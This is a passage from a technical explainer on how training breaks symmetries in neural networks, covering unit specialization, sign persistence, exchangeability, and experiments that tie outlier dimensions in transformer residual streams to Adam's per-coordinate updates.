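This is the same failure of equivariance as before, since rotating a network's inputs is equivalent to rotating its first-layer weights. To correct it, DePavia and colleagues sampled gradients at random weights, used them to compute new coordinates for the weights, and ran Adam in those coordinates. Because these coordinates rotate with the data, the boundary rotates too, and Adam again learned a bent boundary at every angle they tried. However, they had to raise Adam's small constant ε from 10⁻⁸ to 3, which makes its steps much closer to those of gradient descent. The task is also very small, and its loss is a simple correlation between output and label that few practitioners would use. The experiment shows that a slight rotation can change the kind of solution Adam finds, but does not measure how often this happens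 in large networks.

### What breaks each symmetry

The table below assumes Gaussian starting weights and, for the residual stream, a normalization step with one shared gain. "One run" means that each trained network lacks the symmetry, although the distribution over many runs keeps it.

| Symmetry | Does it hold at the start? | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder hidden units or attention heads | Yes | One run |
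| Flip the sign of a tanh unit | Yes | One run |
| Flip the sign of a ReLU unit | In the weights' distribution, not in the function | Activation function |
| Rotate the hidden units | In the weights' distribution, not in the function | Activation function |
| Rotate the first layer's weights in input space | In the weights' distribution, not in the function | Data; Adam adds a dependence on the input axes |
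| Rotate a head's query-key coordinates, without RoPE | Yes | One run under gradient descent; the optimizer under Adam |
| Rotate a head's value-output coordinates | Yes | One run under gradient descent; the optimizer under Adam |
| Rotate the residual stream | Yes | One run under gradient descent; the optimizer under Adam |
| Reorder the residual stream's coordinates or flip their signs | Yes | One run |

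## How hidden units become different: permutation and sign symmetry

Although gradient descent and Adam preserve the reordering symmetry across runs, the units of any one trained network do different things. Random initialization gives each unit different starting weights, and training amplifies the differences. If one unit of a layer ends up detecting curves, the random seed determines which unit it is.

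For Adam, the symmetry across runs depends on conditions that *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) states. The optimizer's running averages must start at zero, interchangeable weights must share the same settings, and neither the batch loss nor the stopping rule may depend on how the units are numbered. For example, giving unit 7 a higher learning rate than the other units in its layer would break the symmetry both across runs and within each run.

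### Why identical units stay identical

Suppose two hidden units have the same incoming weights u and the same outgoing weight v. If e is the network's error on an input x, gradient descent changes each outgoing weight in proportion to e·σ(u·x) and each set of incoming weights in proportion to e·v·σ′(u·x)·x. Both expressions are the same for the two units, so the units receive the same update and stay identical.

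The same holds for any deterministic update rule U that is equivariant under reordering, including Adam. Let g be the swap of the two units. Since the units are identical, gθ = θ, so gU(θ) = U(gθ) = U(θ), and the units are still identical after the update. A layer that starts with all its units equal can never compute more than a single unit with a larger outgoing weight could. If only the incoming weights match, the different outgoing weights produce different gradients and the units separate.

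Suppose the two units differ by a small amount δ along one of the principal directions of the loss's curvature. Swapping the units turns δ into −δ and leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss has no slope at δ = 0. Near that point, the loss is approximately L₀ + ½λδ², where L₀ is the loss at δ = 0 and λ is the curvature. One gradient descent step of size η therefore multiplies δ by approximately 1 − ηλ. The difference shrinks if the curvature is positive and grows exponentially if it is negative.

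With λ = −0.1 and η = 0.1, the difference grows by 1 percent a step. A difference of 10⁻⁷, about the size of a rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic, reaches 1 after ln(10⁷)/ln(1.01), or about 1,620 steps. Starting from 10⁻³ takes 694 steps, so making the initial difference 10,000 times larger cuts the time by only a little over half. The formula becomes inaccurate as the units move apart and the curvature changes, but the difference is tiny for most of these steps.

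Whether λ is negative depends on the error that remains. Take a one-dimensional input, hold the outgoing weights fixed and move the two incoming weights to u + a and u − a. The first-order changes in the output cancel, leaving a change of about v·σ″(ux)·x²·a². If that change reduces the error on average over the data, the loss falls and the curvature is negative. If the network already fits every example, the curvature in this direction is zero and nothing drives the units apart. (For ReLU, σ″ is zero except at the kink, so only inputs close to the point where the unit switches on contribute.)

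### Networks that started with identical features

Avoiding identical units was one of the original reasons for starting from random weights. In *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020), Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry tested how little randomness is enough. They built ConstNet, an image classifier whose starting weights were almost all zero, so the features within each layer were identical. They trained it for 300 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and varied the source of noise.

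| Starting weights | Noise during training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Default GPU arithmetic | 95.40% |
| Identical features | 1% dropout | 95.46% |
| Identical features | Default GPU arithmetic | 95.37% |
| Identical features | None | 24.79% |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each step. The GPU noise arises because parallel computation can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes how they are rounded. These rounding errors were enough to make the units differ, and in almost all layers the average correlation between the units' weights ended up similar whether the units started with random or identical weights.

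Hardware noise did not reliably make the units different, however. On some hardware, runs with no other noise stayed at 10 percent accuracy, the level of guessing, for a random number of epochs, and adding dropout prevented this. Runs from identical features also tended to lag a few epochs behind runs from random weights, and they failed completely at some high learning rates where runs from random weights still trained. Exponential growth from a tiny difference would produce such a delay. At 391 steps per epoch, the 1,620 steps in the example above would take about four epochs, which is close to the observed lag, but Blumenfeld and colleagues didn't measure the curvature, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

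Differences between units must also be able to pass through the network. Blumenfeld and colleagues showed this with a second network, LeakyNet, in which 13 layers can each start as either an identity layer or an averaging layer. An identity layer passes each feature on unchanged, while an averaging layer gives every unit the mean of all the features, which erases most of the differences that arose earlier. Accuracy was 94 percent with no averaging layers, 88 percent with five and 30 percent with all 13.

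### Specialization in stages

With small random starting weights, units can specialize a few at a time. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) give a theory of this in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still curves downward in some direction. In their theory, training passes close to a series of saddles, and at each one the wide network computes a function that a narrower network could compute.

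Some saddle points exist because a wide network can contain a copy of a narrow one. Suppose a narrow network has reached zero gradient without fitting the data, and one of its units has an outgoing weight of 4. Replacing this unit with two copies whose outgoing weights are 1 and 3 leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient is still zero. Under mild conditions, the resulting point is a saddle of the wider network.

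Zhang and colleagues also prove that units, once equal, stay equal, and that in a ReLU network without biases, units with proportional weights stay proportional. In either case the network behaves as if it had fewer units. Leaving a saddle typically breaks one of these relations, which adds one effective unit. The loss then falls quickly until the network has learned what it can with that many units, and flattens out near the next saddle.

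The proofs use gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. By the swap argument, equal units also stay equal under Adam, but proportional units don't stay proportional. If two units have weights (1, 2) and (2, 4), their gradients are also in the ratio 1 to 2, and gradient descent preserves the proportion. But Adam's first step moves every weight by the same amount. A step of −0.1 in each coordinate gives (0.9, 1.9) and (1.9, 3.9), which are no longer proportional.

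The reason the stages are separated in time depends on how a unit's contribution varies with its incoming weights. When the contribution is linear in those weights, as in a network with no activation function, the stages separate because input and output are more strongly correlated along some directions than others. All units grow together along the direction with the strongest correlation, at a rate proportional to its strength. If this direction grows twice as fast as the next, then by the time it has grown by a factor of 1,000, the next has grown by a factor of only about 32. The units therefore become nearly proportional to one another.

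When the contribution is quadratic, as it is for a head in linear self-attention (attention without the softmax), the starting weights determine which unit grows first. The simplest equation of this kind is dv/dt = v², with solution v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). Suppose one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009. At t = 99 the first has reached 1 and the second only about 0.08, so an 11 percent lead has grown to a factor of 12. Reordering the starting weights would put a different unit ahead, so across runs every unit is equally likely to grow first.

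Zhang and colleagues prove these results about early growth for two-layer models with very small Gaussian starting weights and squared error. Their argument that training then continues from saddle to saddle is heuristic, and they support it with simulations. The two mechanisms make different predictions, which the simulations confirmed:

- Adding heads to linear self-attention shortened the plateaus, because with more random draws the largest starting values lie closer together. Adding units to a linear network had little effect.
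- Making all the correlations in the data equally strong removed every plateau but the first in linear networks. In linear self-attention it only shortened them.

Larger starting weights also shortened the plateaus, and the theory predicts that large, unstructured random weights generally remove the stages. Tanh is another exception, because it is nearly linear close to zero, where the units first become proportional, but doesn't keep them proportional as they grow. Some deep networks also learned in stages in the simulations, but the timing analysis doesn't cover them. It is not yet known which layers of a transformer gain effective units at each stage.

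### Sign symmetry at the start

Three facts about signs are easy to confuse.

**Random weights are symmetric in sign.** A Gaussian or uniform distribution centered on zero gives W and −W the same probability, so each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative.

**The initial output is as likely to be f as −f.** Negating the last matrix W₂ negates the output for every input, and −W₂ is as likely as W₂ at initialization. This holds for any activation function, as long as the output has no fixed bias and W₂ shares no weights with the rest of the network. The output for any input therefore averages to zero over random initializations. Training breaks this symmetry because the loss compares the output with fixed targets, so a network trained to output y is not equally likely to output −y.

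**ReLU activations have a positive mean from the start.** If a unit's input is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, its mean output is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. Negating the unit's incoming weights turns ReLU(z) into ReLU(−z), which is also never negative, so the sign symmetry of the weights doesn't bring the mean to zero.

The next matrix turns this positive mean into a shift that is similar for all inputs. The shift's direction varies randomly between seeds but is fixed within a network. Li, Tong and colleagues (*Transformers Are Born Biased*, 2026) found the effect of such a shift in untrained language models. They fed random token sequences to a small GPT-2-style model, which uses GELU, and recorded the most likely next token. A single token was the most likely for 2.6 to 6.8 percent of the sequences, depending on the seed and sequence length. If the predictions were spread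 evenly over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each token would get 0.002 percent. The researchers trace the preference to GELU's asymmetry, which pulls the vectors for different inputs toward a common direction, and to attention, which strengthens the pull by averaging.

In a LLaMA-2-style model of the same size, the top token never exceeded 0.1 percent, probably because the model's SwiGLU activation includes a second factor that is linear in its own random weights. That factor is as likely to be positive as negative, so the product averages to zero over random initializations. The preferences that do arise persist through training, and Li, Tong and colleagues use them to distinguish models that differ only in their random seed.

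### How often weights change sign during training

In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on synthetic sequences for 5,000 steps with Adam. The share of weights whose sign differed from the start typically stayed well below one half, which is the share expected if a weight's final sign were independent of its starting sign.

Their explanation is that a weight can change sign only by passing through zero, and most weights rarely get close. They count a flip when a weight moves from clearly positive to clearly negative, or the reverse. Let h be the probability that a weight ever comes close to zero, and g an upper limit on the probability that it returns there after leaving. The probability of at least k flips is then at most h·g^(k−1), plus a small allowance for steps big enough to jump across the region near zero. If h = 0.1 and g = 0.2, at most 0.4 percent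 of weights would flip three times or more, ignoring that allowance. The flip counts in a small character-level model roughly followed this pattern at several learning rates.

Sakai and Ichikawa also estimated h and g for models with 31 million to 12.9 billion weights, and both fell as the models grew. But they trained each model for only 1,000 steps, with one short passage of Shakespeare per step, so this is evidence about early training and doesn't show that a fully trained language model of that size keeps its starting signs. They also found that the signs in finished models such as TinyLlama look statistically like coin tosses, which is consistent with the starting signs persisting, but also with many signs flipping at random.

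Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) found a very different figure in *Sign-In to the Lottery*. They trained ResNet50, an image classifier, on the large ImageNet dataset with three methods that gradually arrive at a network in which 90 percent of the weights are zero. About half the signs differed from their initial values, close to what chance would give. Most of the changes came in the first ten epochs, while the learning rate was still rising, and few came afterward.

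The learned signs mattered more than the learned magnitudes. One of the methods produced a network with 74.7 percent accuracy. Gadhikar and colleagues kept its pattern of zeros and retrained it from new starting weights. Accuracy was 74.9 percent with the learned signs and random magnitudes, but 70.9 percent with the learned magnitudes and random signs, barely better than the 70.6 percent with entirely random weights.

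The two measurements differ in architecture, data, length of training and sparsity, so neither refutes the other. Sparsity may explain part of the difference, since methods that remove weights push many of them toward zero, where signs change easily. Sakai and Ichikawa find that signs stop persisting when weights are pulled toward zero strongly enough. Starting signs can persist for thousands of steps in some networks and be lost within ten epochs in others.

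Earlier work on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that trains well by itself, suggested that the signs of weights carry information. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) chose subnetworks by keeping the weights that became large in training without changing sign. With every remaining weight set to its starting sign and one shared magnitude, these subnetworks reached up to 86 percent accuracy on handwritten digits and 41 percent on CIFAR-10 without any training. *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function of artificial neural networks* (2020) also observed that weights with large starting values tend to grow further and keep their sign.

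In *Feedback alignment in deep convolutional networks* (2018), however, many signs were still changing after 300,000 batches. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) found that only 9 percent of signs changed between steps 500 and 2,000 in a small image classifier, but that those changes affected how well subnetworks trained afterward. For a model with one hidden unit, Gadhikar and Burkholz prove in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding* (2024) that a pruning method that continues from the trained weights can recover from bad initial signs in cases where a method that returns to the original weights fails.

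All these studies compare a network with its own starting point. Comparing signs between two separately trained networks would first require matching their units, since unit 7 in one has no special relation to unit 7 in the other.

### Exchangeable units need not be independent

At the start, the units of a layer are independent draws from the same distribution. Training makes them dependent, because every unit's update depends on an error to which all the units contribute. But reordering the units still leaves their joint distribution unchanged, a property called exchangeability. In *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs*, Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher (2018) show that both the rows and the columns of a weight matrix between two hidden layers are exchangeable. In the first matrix only the rows are, because the columns correspond to particular inputs. *Exchangeability in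 Neural Network and its Application to Dynamic Pruning* (2025) extends the result to the values the units compute for any given input.

Suppose training always makes exactly one of 100 units large, as the quadratic model does in its first stage. The units are exchangeable, so each has a 1 percent chance of being the large one. If each unit instead became large independently with the same probability, 37 percent of runs would have no large unit and 26 percent would have more than one. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the units jointly, because any single unit is large in 1 percent of runs in both.

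Units can also depend on each other through something they all share. Suppose each run has a hidden value A, equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each unit's weight is A plus independent noise with mean zero. The weights are exchangeable and have mean zero across runs. Within any one run, though, the average over 10,000 units is close to 1 or −1, and adding more units doesn't bring it to zero. By de Finetti's theorem, the members of any infinite exchangeable sequence are independent and identically distributed given a shared random quantity such as A. As a result, the average over the units of a single, very wide trained network may stay random and differ from the average over runs. Tsuchida and colleagues call this the ergodic problem.

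In some limits, trained units become independent again. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018) prove this in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* for networks with one hidden layer, as the width and the number of SGD steps grow together. With the scaling they use, each unit affects the others only through an average over the layer, and in the limit that average is no longer random. The result doesn't carry over directly to deeper networks. *A mean-field limit for certain deep neural networks* (2019) finds that individual weights remain dependent even at infinite width, and only paths through the network that share no weights become independent.

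Real networks also have finite width, and *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (2025) notes that earlier results typically do not bound how far a network of a given width is from the infinite-width limit. Because the units are exchangeable, an analysis can treat any unit of a trained layer as typical across runs. But if an estimate also treats the units as independent, it can be wrong even when it describes each unit correctly.

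## Training experiments that isolate the cause of preferred axes

Adam treats each coordinate separately, so it could give the residual stream preferred axes, but the symmetry argument doesn't establish whether it does in practice. Several groups have tested this by training transformers with one design choice changed, such as the normalization step, the coordinates in which the weights are stored, or the optimizer.

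### Rotations in a 200-million-parameter model

Tim Dettmers had found that a few residual-stream coordinates in large language models held values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. Elhage and colleagues looked for the same effect in a 200-million-parameter transformer with 1,280 residual coordinates. They called a coordinate an outlier dimension if its absolute value exceeded 6 anywhere in a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of them. The average kurtosis was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the activations, so the large values lay along the native axes.

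LayerNorm was one possible cause, because its mean subtraction and separate gains both depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with RMSNorm and one shared gain instead. It performed as well as the baseline, and its activations were at least as heavy-tailed. Outliers can therefore form even when the normalization step doesn't depend on the axes.

Rounding was another possible cause. Computers store numbers to a fixed number of significant digits, so adding a small number to a large one loses part of the small one. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 0.4 gives 1,000. A model might therefore benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates, as Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested. If a trained model relied on this separation, rotating it would mix the coordinates and should increase its loss, but rotation barely changed the loss.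 Rounding could still matter during training, when gradients also vary widely in size.

To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations. Each model rotated the residual vector whenever a block read from it and applied an inverse rotation whenever a block wrote to it. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one for every read and write.

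The shared rotation R changes only the coordinates in which the computer stores and sums the residual stream. If x is the stored residual vector, every block receives Rx. When a block outputs u, the model adds R⁻¹u to x, which adds u to Rx. Rx therefore behaves exactly like the residual stream of an ordinary model, and Adam makes the same updates, apart from rounding. After training, the kurtosis was about 3 in the stored coordinates, while the coordinates of Rx were about as heavy-tailed as the baseline's. If rounding in the stream's sums had caused the outliers, they would have appeared in the stored coordinates instead.

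With independent rotations, the blocks no longer shared coordinates. The kurtosis of the stream was again about 3, and the inputs to the blocks had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. Large outliers therefore seem to require many layers working in the same coordinates. Both rotated models reached the baseline's loss, so a transformer of this size doesn't need outliers to perform well.

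These results tie the outliers to the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues mainly suspected Adam, because it sets a separate step size for each stored weight and they knew of no stronger axis-dependent operation that they had not already ruled out. But they did not train a model with a different optimizer, and they said an unidentified mechanism might also contribute. For instance, drawing the initial weights from a uniform distribution would single out the same coordinates as Adam does.

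### Replacing Adam with SGD

A 2024 experiment compared Adam with SGD with momentum by training a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a synthetic collection of simple children's stories. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 by the end of training under Adam but stayed at about 0 throughout under SGD. SGD needed roughly 16 times as many steps, but it reached the same loss, so the SGD model can't have avoided outliers simply by learning less.

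*S2D* (2026), which proposes a way to make models easier to compress, cites this contrast as evidence that the extreme size of outliers comes mostly from optimization. It also cites a finding that making Adam's steps less adaptive reduces outliers. However, the TinyStories comparison used only one very small model, one unusually simple dataset and one measure.

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared optimizers on ordinary web text, using a GPT-2 model ten times larger than the TinyStories model. The kurtosis (not excess kurtosis) was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp and about 3 with SGD. RMSProp rescales gradient entries as Adam does but doesn't average them, so rescaling alone is enough to produce outliers. But the SGD model predicted text worst, so its lack of outliers could partly reflect weaker training. The TinyStories comparison used a smaller model but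 doesn't have this problem. Kaul and colleagues also found that outliers persisted under Adam with a single normalization gain, in agreement with Elhage and colleagues.

Per-token kurtosis doesn't show whether the same coordinates are large at every token. *Understanding and Minimising* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) studied how the architecture and the optimizer affect outliers, partly by measuring the kurtosis of neurons' activation norms. This measure compares the overall size of each neuron's activations across tokens, so it responds to neurons that are repeatedly large. Kaul and colleagues observed directly that, in trained language models, the same coordinates are large whatever the input.

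Replacing Adam with SGD restores rotation equivariance but also removes the adaptive step sizes. Kaul and colleagues separated these two effects with OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients by fixed orthogonal matrices, computes Adam's averages and steps in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the steps back. Its step sizes still adapt, but in coordinates unrelated to the model's native axes. Together with a modified softmax that lets attention heads ignore every token, OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 with no loss in performance. The modified softmax alone did not remove the outliers. This suggests that adaptive steps produce outliers only when Adam computes them along the native axes.

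### A trillion-token model without outliers

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent outliers at a more realistic scale. They trained LLaMA-style models with 1.4 billion parameters, using Muon instead of Adam for the weight matrices inside the blocks. They kept Adam for the embeddings because using Muon there slowed training by a further 6 percent.

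This leaves two sources of axis dependence, the separate normalization gains and Adam's updates to the embeddings. Park and colleagues replaced the gains with one shared gain. They also placed a learned square matrix between the embeddings and the residual stream, and another between the stream and the output layer, to keep any preferred axes of the embeddings out of the stream. These matrices start out orthogonal and mix the coordinates. After training, they can be multiplied into the neighbouring embedding matrices, so the model keeps its standard architecture.

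With both changes, Muon trains every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, and the normalization step is rotation-invariant. If the starting weights are also rotation-invariant, the invariance lemma predicts an excess kurtosis of about 0. Park and colleagues trained six versions on 100 billion tokens each:

| Optimizer in the blocks | Optimizer for embeddings | Normalization gain | Extra matrices at the embeddings | Excess kurtosis |
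|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | Separate | No | 1,818.56 |
| Muon | Adam | Separate | No | 1,575.12 |
| Muon | Adam | Separate | Yes | 703.23 |
| Muon | Muon | Separate | No | 361.35 |
| Muon | Adam | Shared | No | 66.69 |
| Muon | Adam | Shared | Yes | 0.04 |

Using Muon only inside the blocks lowered the excess kurtosis by just 13 percent. This is consistent with the SGD results, because SGD trained the whole model in the TinyStories experiment, including the embeddings. Extending Muon to the embeddings lowered the excess kurtosis much further, to 361, but the separate gains still gave individual coordinates a special role. Only the version that met the lemma's conditions on the optimizer and the normalization step had an excess kurtosis close to 0.

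The shared gain reduced excess kurtosis from 1,575 to 67 here, but it had not removed the outliers in the Adam-trained models of Elhage and Kaul, probably because Adam can produce outliers with or without separate gains. Once Muon has replaced Adam in most of the network, the gains become one of the main remaining causes. Park and colleagues conclude that outliers formed anywhere in the network spread through the rest of it. The reductions in the table don't measure how much each component contributes to the outliers, because the fourth powers in kurtosis exaggerate differences between large outliers and the components' effects depend on one another.

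The table also lacks two useful combinations. A model with Muon throughout and a shared gain should have no outliers even without the extra matrices. A model with Adam throughout, a shared gain and the extra matrices would show how much Muon contributes once the other changes are in place.

Removing the outliers barely changed the model's performance before compression. The Adam model averaged 41.5 on ten benchmarks and the final version 41.4, and the final version predicted text slightly better. Park and colleagues then trained the final version on a trillion tokens, and its kurtosis stayed low throughout. With weights and activations stored in 4 bits, it averaged 35.7 on the benchmarks, against 26.5 for an Adam model trained on the same amount of text. Training took about 2 percent longer. They tested only one model size and did not train models with other rotation-equivariant optimizers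 such as Shampoo.

The outlier-free model still had attention sinks, heads that direct most of their attention to the first token or a few others. Such heads therefore don't produce outliers by themselves, although some explanations trace outliers to them. Removing outliers doesn't always identify their cause. For example, *TWEO* adds a term to the loss that reduces extreme activations from over 10,000 to under 20, which shows only that training can suppress them.

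### Why some rotations slow Adam down

Elhage and colleagues' rotated models trained as well as the baseline. But *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Zhang, Maes and colleagues, 2024) found that rotating the parameter space made Adam 16 percent slower on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and 96 percent slower on an image transformer. The results are compatible because the rotations mixed different sets of weights.

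Without changing the model's computation, Zhang and colleagues rotated the gradient at each training step, used Adam to compute an update in the rotated coordinates, and rotated the update back. This procedure should not affect SGD, and they confirmed that it didn't. A rotation matrix for all 124 million weights would be too large to store, so they applied a 768-by-768 rotation to randomly chosen groups of weights, which had much the same effect.

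The experiments varied how widely the rotation mixed the weights. In a weight matrix, the weights leading into one unit form a row, and the weights leaving one input coordinate form a column. Mixing weights within rows did not hurt performance, and GPT-2 improved slightly. Performance got progressively worse when the rotation mixed weights within columns, then within whole matrices, and then across the entire network.

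The rotations that Elhage and colleagues built into their models also change Adam's coordinates. If a matrix W reads from the stream by acting on Rx, where x is the stored vector, its effective matrix is WR. Adam updates W, so it works in coordinates where each row of WR is rotated. This is the row-wise rotation that Zhang and colleagues found harmless. For a matrix V that writes to the stream, the effective matrix is R⁻¹V, and the columns are rotated instead.

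| Experiment | What the rotation mixes | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage, shared rotation | Residual coordinates, in the same way for every block | None |
| Elhage, independent rotations | Residual coordinates, differently for each read and write | None |
| Zhang, within rows | Weights leading into the same unit | None, or a slight gain |
| Zhang, within columns | Weights leaving the same input coordinate | Some slowing |
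| Zhang, global | Weights from the whole network | 16 percent slower for GPT-2, 96 percent for the image transformer |

Zhang and colleagues rotated the columns of every matrix, including those that read from the stream. In a reading matrix, a column contains weights that lead to different hidden units, so rotating it mixed hidden units with one another. The rotations of Elhage and colleagues mixed only residual coordinates, so the column rotations, though they included the writing matrices, don't necessarily predict slowing in the independently rotated model. Similarly, embeddings suffered most of all the layer types when Zhang and colleagues mixed all of a layer's weights, but mixing weights only within each token's vector had no noticeable effect. Rotating the value matrices alone hurt performance even within rows, which fits this explanation less well.

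Mixing weights can hurt training because it averages out differences that Adam would otherwise correct. Suppose the gradients of two weights typically have sizes 1 and 0.01. In the original coordinates, Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, so the two weights move at similar speeds. After a 45-degree rotation, both coordinates have a typical size of about 0.71. Adam then scales them equally, and when the step is rotated back, the second weight moves only a hundredth as far as the first. The weights of rare and common words may differ in this way, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is why embeddings are so sensitive to rotation. They also found that global rotations made Adam's running averages of squared gradients more alike, so step sizes vary less.

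Adam can train well without the native axes, however. Zhang and colleagues also used coordinates taken from the gradient, decomposing each layer's gradient matrix every 250 steps as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal. They then ran Adam on UᵀGV, where G is the current gradient, and this improved on ordinary Adam. Across the rotations they tried, Adam tended to do better when its updates were closer to a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, a form that Muon's updates have by design. In ResNet-50, an image classifier without attention, rotations made little difference.

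Together, the experiments suggest that Adam benefits from setting different step sizes for different tokens, hidden units and layers, but gains little from doing so for different coordinates of the residual stream. If so, the part of Adam's axis dependence that produces outliers does little to speed up training, which would explain why Kaul and colleagues could remove the outliers without hurting performance.

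### Random biases in attention heads

The experiments so far remove preferred axes from the residual stream. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) instead adds a preferred direction inside attention heads. Without rotary encoding, each head has two rotation symmetries, one for its query-key coordinates and one for its value-output coordinates. In a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, each rotation acts on 64 dimensions and has 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 free parameters. Two rotations for each of the 144 heads give 580,608 independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss.

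Silverstein and colleagues removed this rotational freedom by adding random, untrained biases to the queries and values, redrawn for each batch. If b is the query bias, the score of a key k changes from q·k to q·k + b·k. With q = (1, 2), k = (3, 1) and b = (0.5, 0), the score is 5 + 1.5 = 6.5. Rotating q and k by 90 degrees gives (−2, 1) and (−1, 3). Their dot product is still 5, but b·k is now −0.5, so the score falls to 4.5.

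Energy Conserving Descent (ECD) is an optimizer that treats the weights as the position of a particle that moves without friction and slows down as the loss falls. As in mechanics, rotational symmetry implies that angular momentum is conserved. Since ECD keeps the total energy fixed, any energy that goes into rotating a head's coordinates is unavailable for reducing the loss. The weights start without such rotation, but ECD randomly changes their direction of motion to explore more widely, which adds angular momentum.

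The biases substantially improved ECD and narrowed the gap between simple optimizers and more complex ones. With them, ECD became competitive with SOAP on both validation loss and tests of logical reasoning. SOAP runs Adam in coordinates computed from past gradients. ECD stores less information per weight than either Adam or SOAP.

However, besides removing a symmetry, the biases let a head learn to attend more to a whole class of tokens. The term b·k depends on the key but not on the query, so the head can do this by aligning those tokens' keys with the average bias. Models trained with ECD consistently did this for meaningful classes of tokens, and for all the optimizers, greater use of the bias predicted better reasoning scores. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this ability. All the pretraining runs also used the same small model size, so it is unclear how well the method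 scales.

### Activation functions that preserve rotations

In *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026) changed the activation function and tested whether neighbouring layers still respond to similar directions. A weight matrix's leading right singular vector is the input direction it amplifies most. The paper defines geometric continuity as the average absolute cosine between these vectors in adjacent layers. It equals 1 if all layers share a direction, and is about 0.05 for random directions in 256 dimensions. Continuity shows whether layers use compatible coordinates, which the independent rotations of Elhage and colleagues suggest is necessary for large outliers. It doesn't test for preferred native axes, because layers can share a direction that lies along no axis.

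One set of experiments used 16-layer residual networks trained with Adam to classify handwritten digits. Each layer computes h + σ(Wh) from its input h. The activations tested included σ(z) = z/‖z‖, which separates the effect of nonlinearity from that of symmetry breaking because it is nonlinear but commutes with every rotation.

| Activation | Commutes with rotations? | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
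| ReLU | No | 0.959 |
| Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.1 | No | 0.911 |
| Tanh | No | 0.846 |
| z/‖z‖ | Yes | 0.435 |
| None | Yes | 0.257 |

An earlier version of the paper used z·tanh(‖z‖) as the rotation-preserving activation. For the vectors that occur in this network, that function almost equals z, so the earlier test effectively used another linear network. The new activation is about as nonlinear as the leaky ReLU by the paper's measure, but has less than half the leaky ReLU's continuity.

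Adam's dependence on coordinates can be measured directly in the linear network. Each layer multiplies its input by I + W, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying one layer's matrix on the left by an invertible matrix M, and the next layer's on the right by M⁻¹, leaves the network's function unchanged. The gradient has no component along such changes, but Adam's step can. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4), the loss has no slope along (4, −3). Adam's first step is along (1, 1), and its component in that flat direction is about 14 percent of its length. In the linear network, components along changes that leave the function the same made up 38 to 86 percent of the length of Adam's updates.

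Starting from very small weights, the linear network reached a continuity of 0.99 after one epoch, but continuity fell to about 0.19 by epoch 15. Between those epochs, the leading directions turned by 83 to 90 degrees, compared with 15 to 31 degrees in a ReLU network. Jeong and colleagues then removed the components along flat directions from every update. Continuity stayed between 0.83 and 0.93 over the period in which it fell to 0.16 without the correction. Although these runs used a single seed, the intervention is good evidence that Adam's movement along flat directions caused the drop in continuity.

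The same explanation doesn't work for z/‖z‖, because any nonlinearity in this architecture prevents neighbouring layers from rotating independently without changing the function. With z/‖z‖, the gradients summed over training already had a continuity of only 0.480, against 0.961 with ReLU, and most of that continuity carried over to the weights. The lower continuity therefore comes mainly from less similar gradients, not from drift. The configurations ranked the same under SGD with momentum, so Adam's drift is probably not the only reason that the linear network scored lower than the ReLU network.

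Jeong and colleagues also trained an 8-layer transformer with 34 million parameters. Removing the activation from its MLP blocks lowered the continuity of the gate matrices, whose outputs normally pass through that activation, from 0.66 to 0.37. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 41.9 to 43.2. This comparison used one seed, and the multiplication inside each MLP block still broke rotation symmetry without the activation.

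In Llama-3.1-8B, continuity was 0.82 for the query matrices but only 0.13 for the value matrices, whose outputs don't pass through their own nonlinearity. Jeong and colleagues added a nonlinearity to the value vectors of their small transformer, which removes the rotation symmetry between the value and output matrices. Across three seeds, continuity rose from 0.04 to 0.47 for the value matrices' leading output directions and from 0.20 to 0.33 for their leading input directions, with no clear change in perplexity. Rotating a head's value coordinates changes the output directions but not the input directions, so the freedom to rotate can't by itself explain the 0.13 in Llama.

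## Outlier dimensions in trained language models

Most of the training experiments used small models. Released language models also have outliers on their native axes, and these are often much larger. The most extreme values appear at a few predictable tokens.

### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

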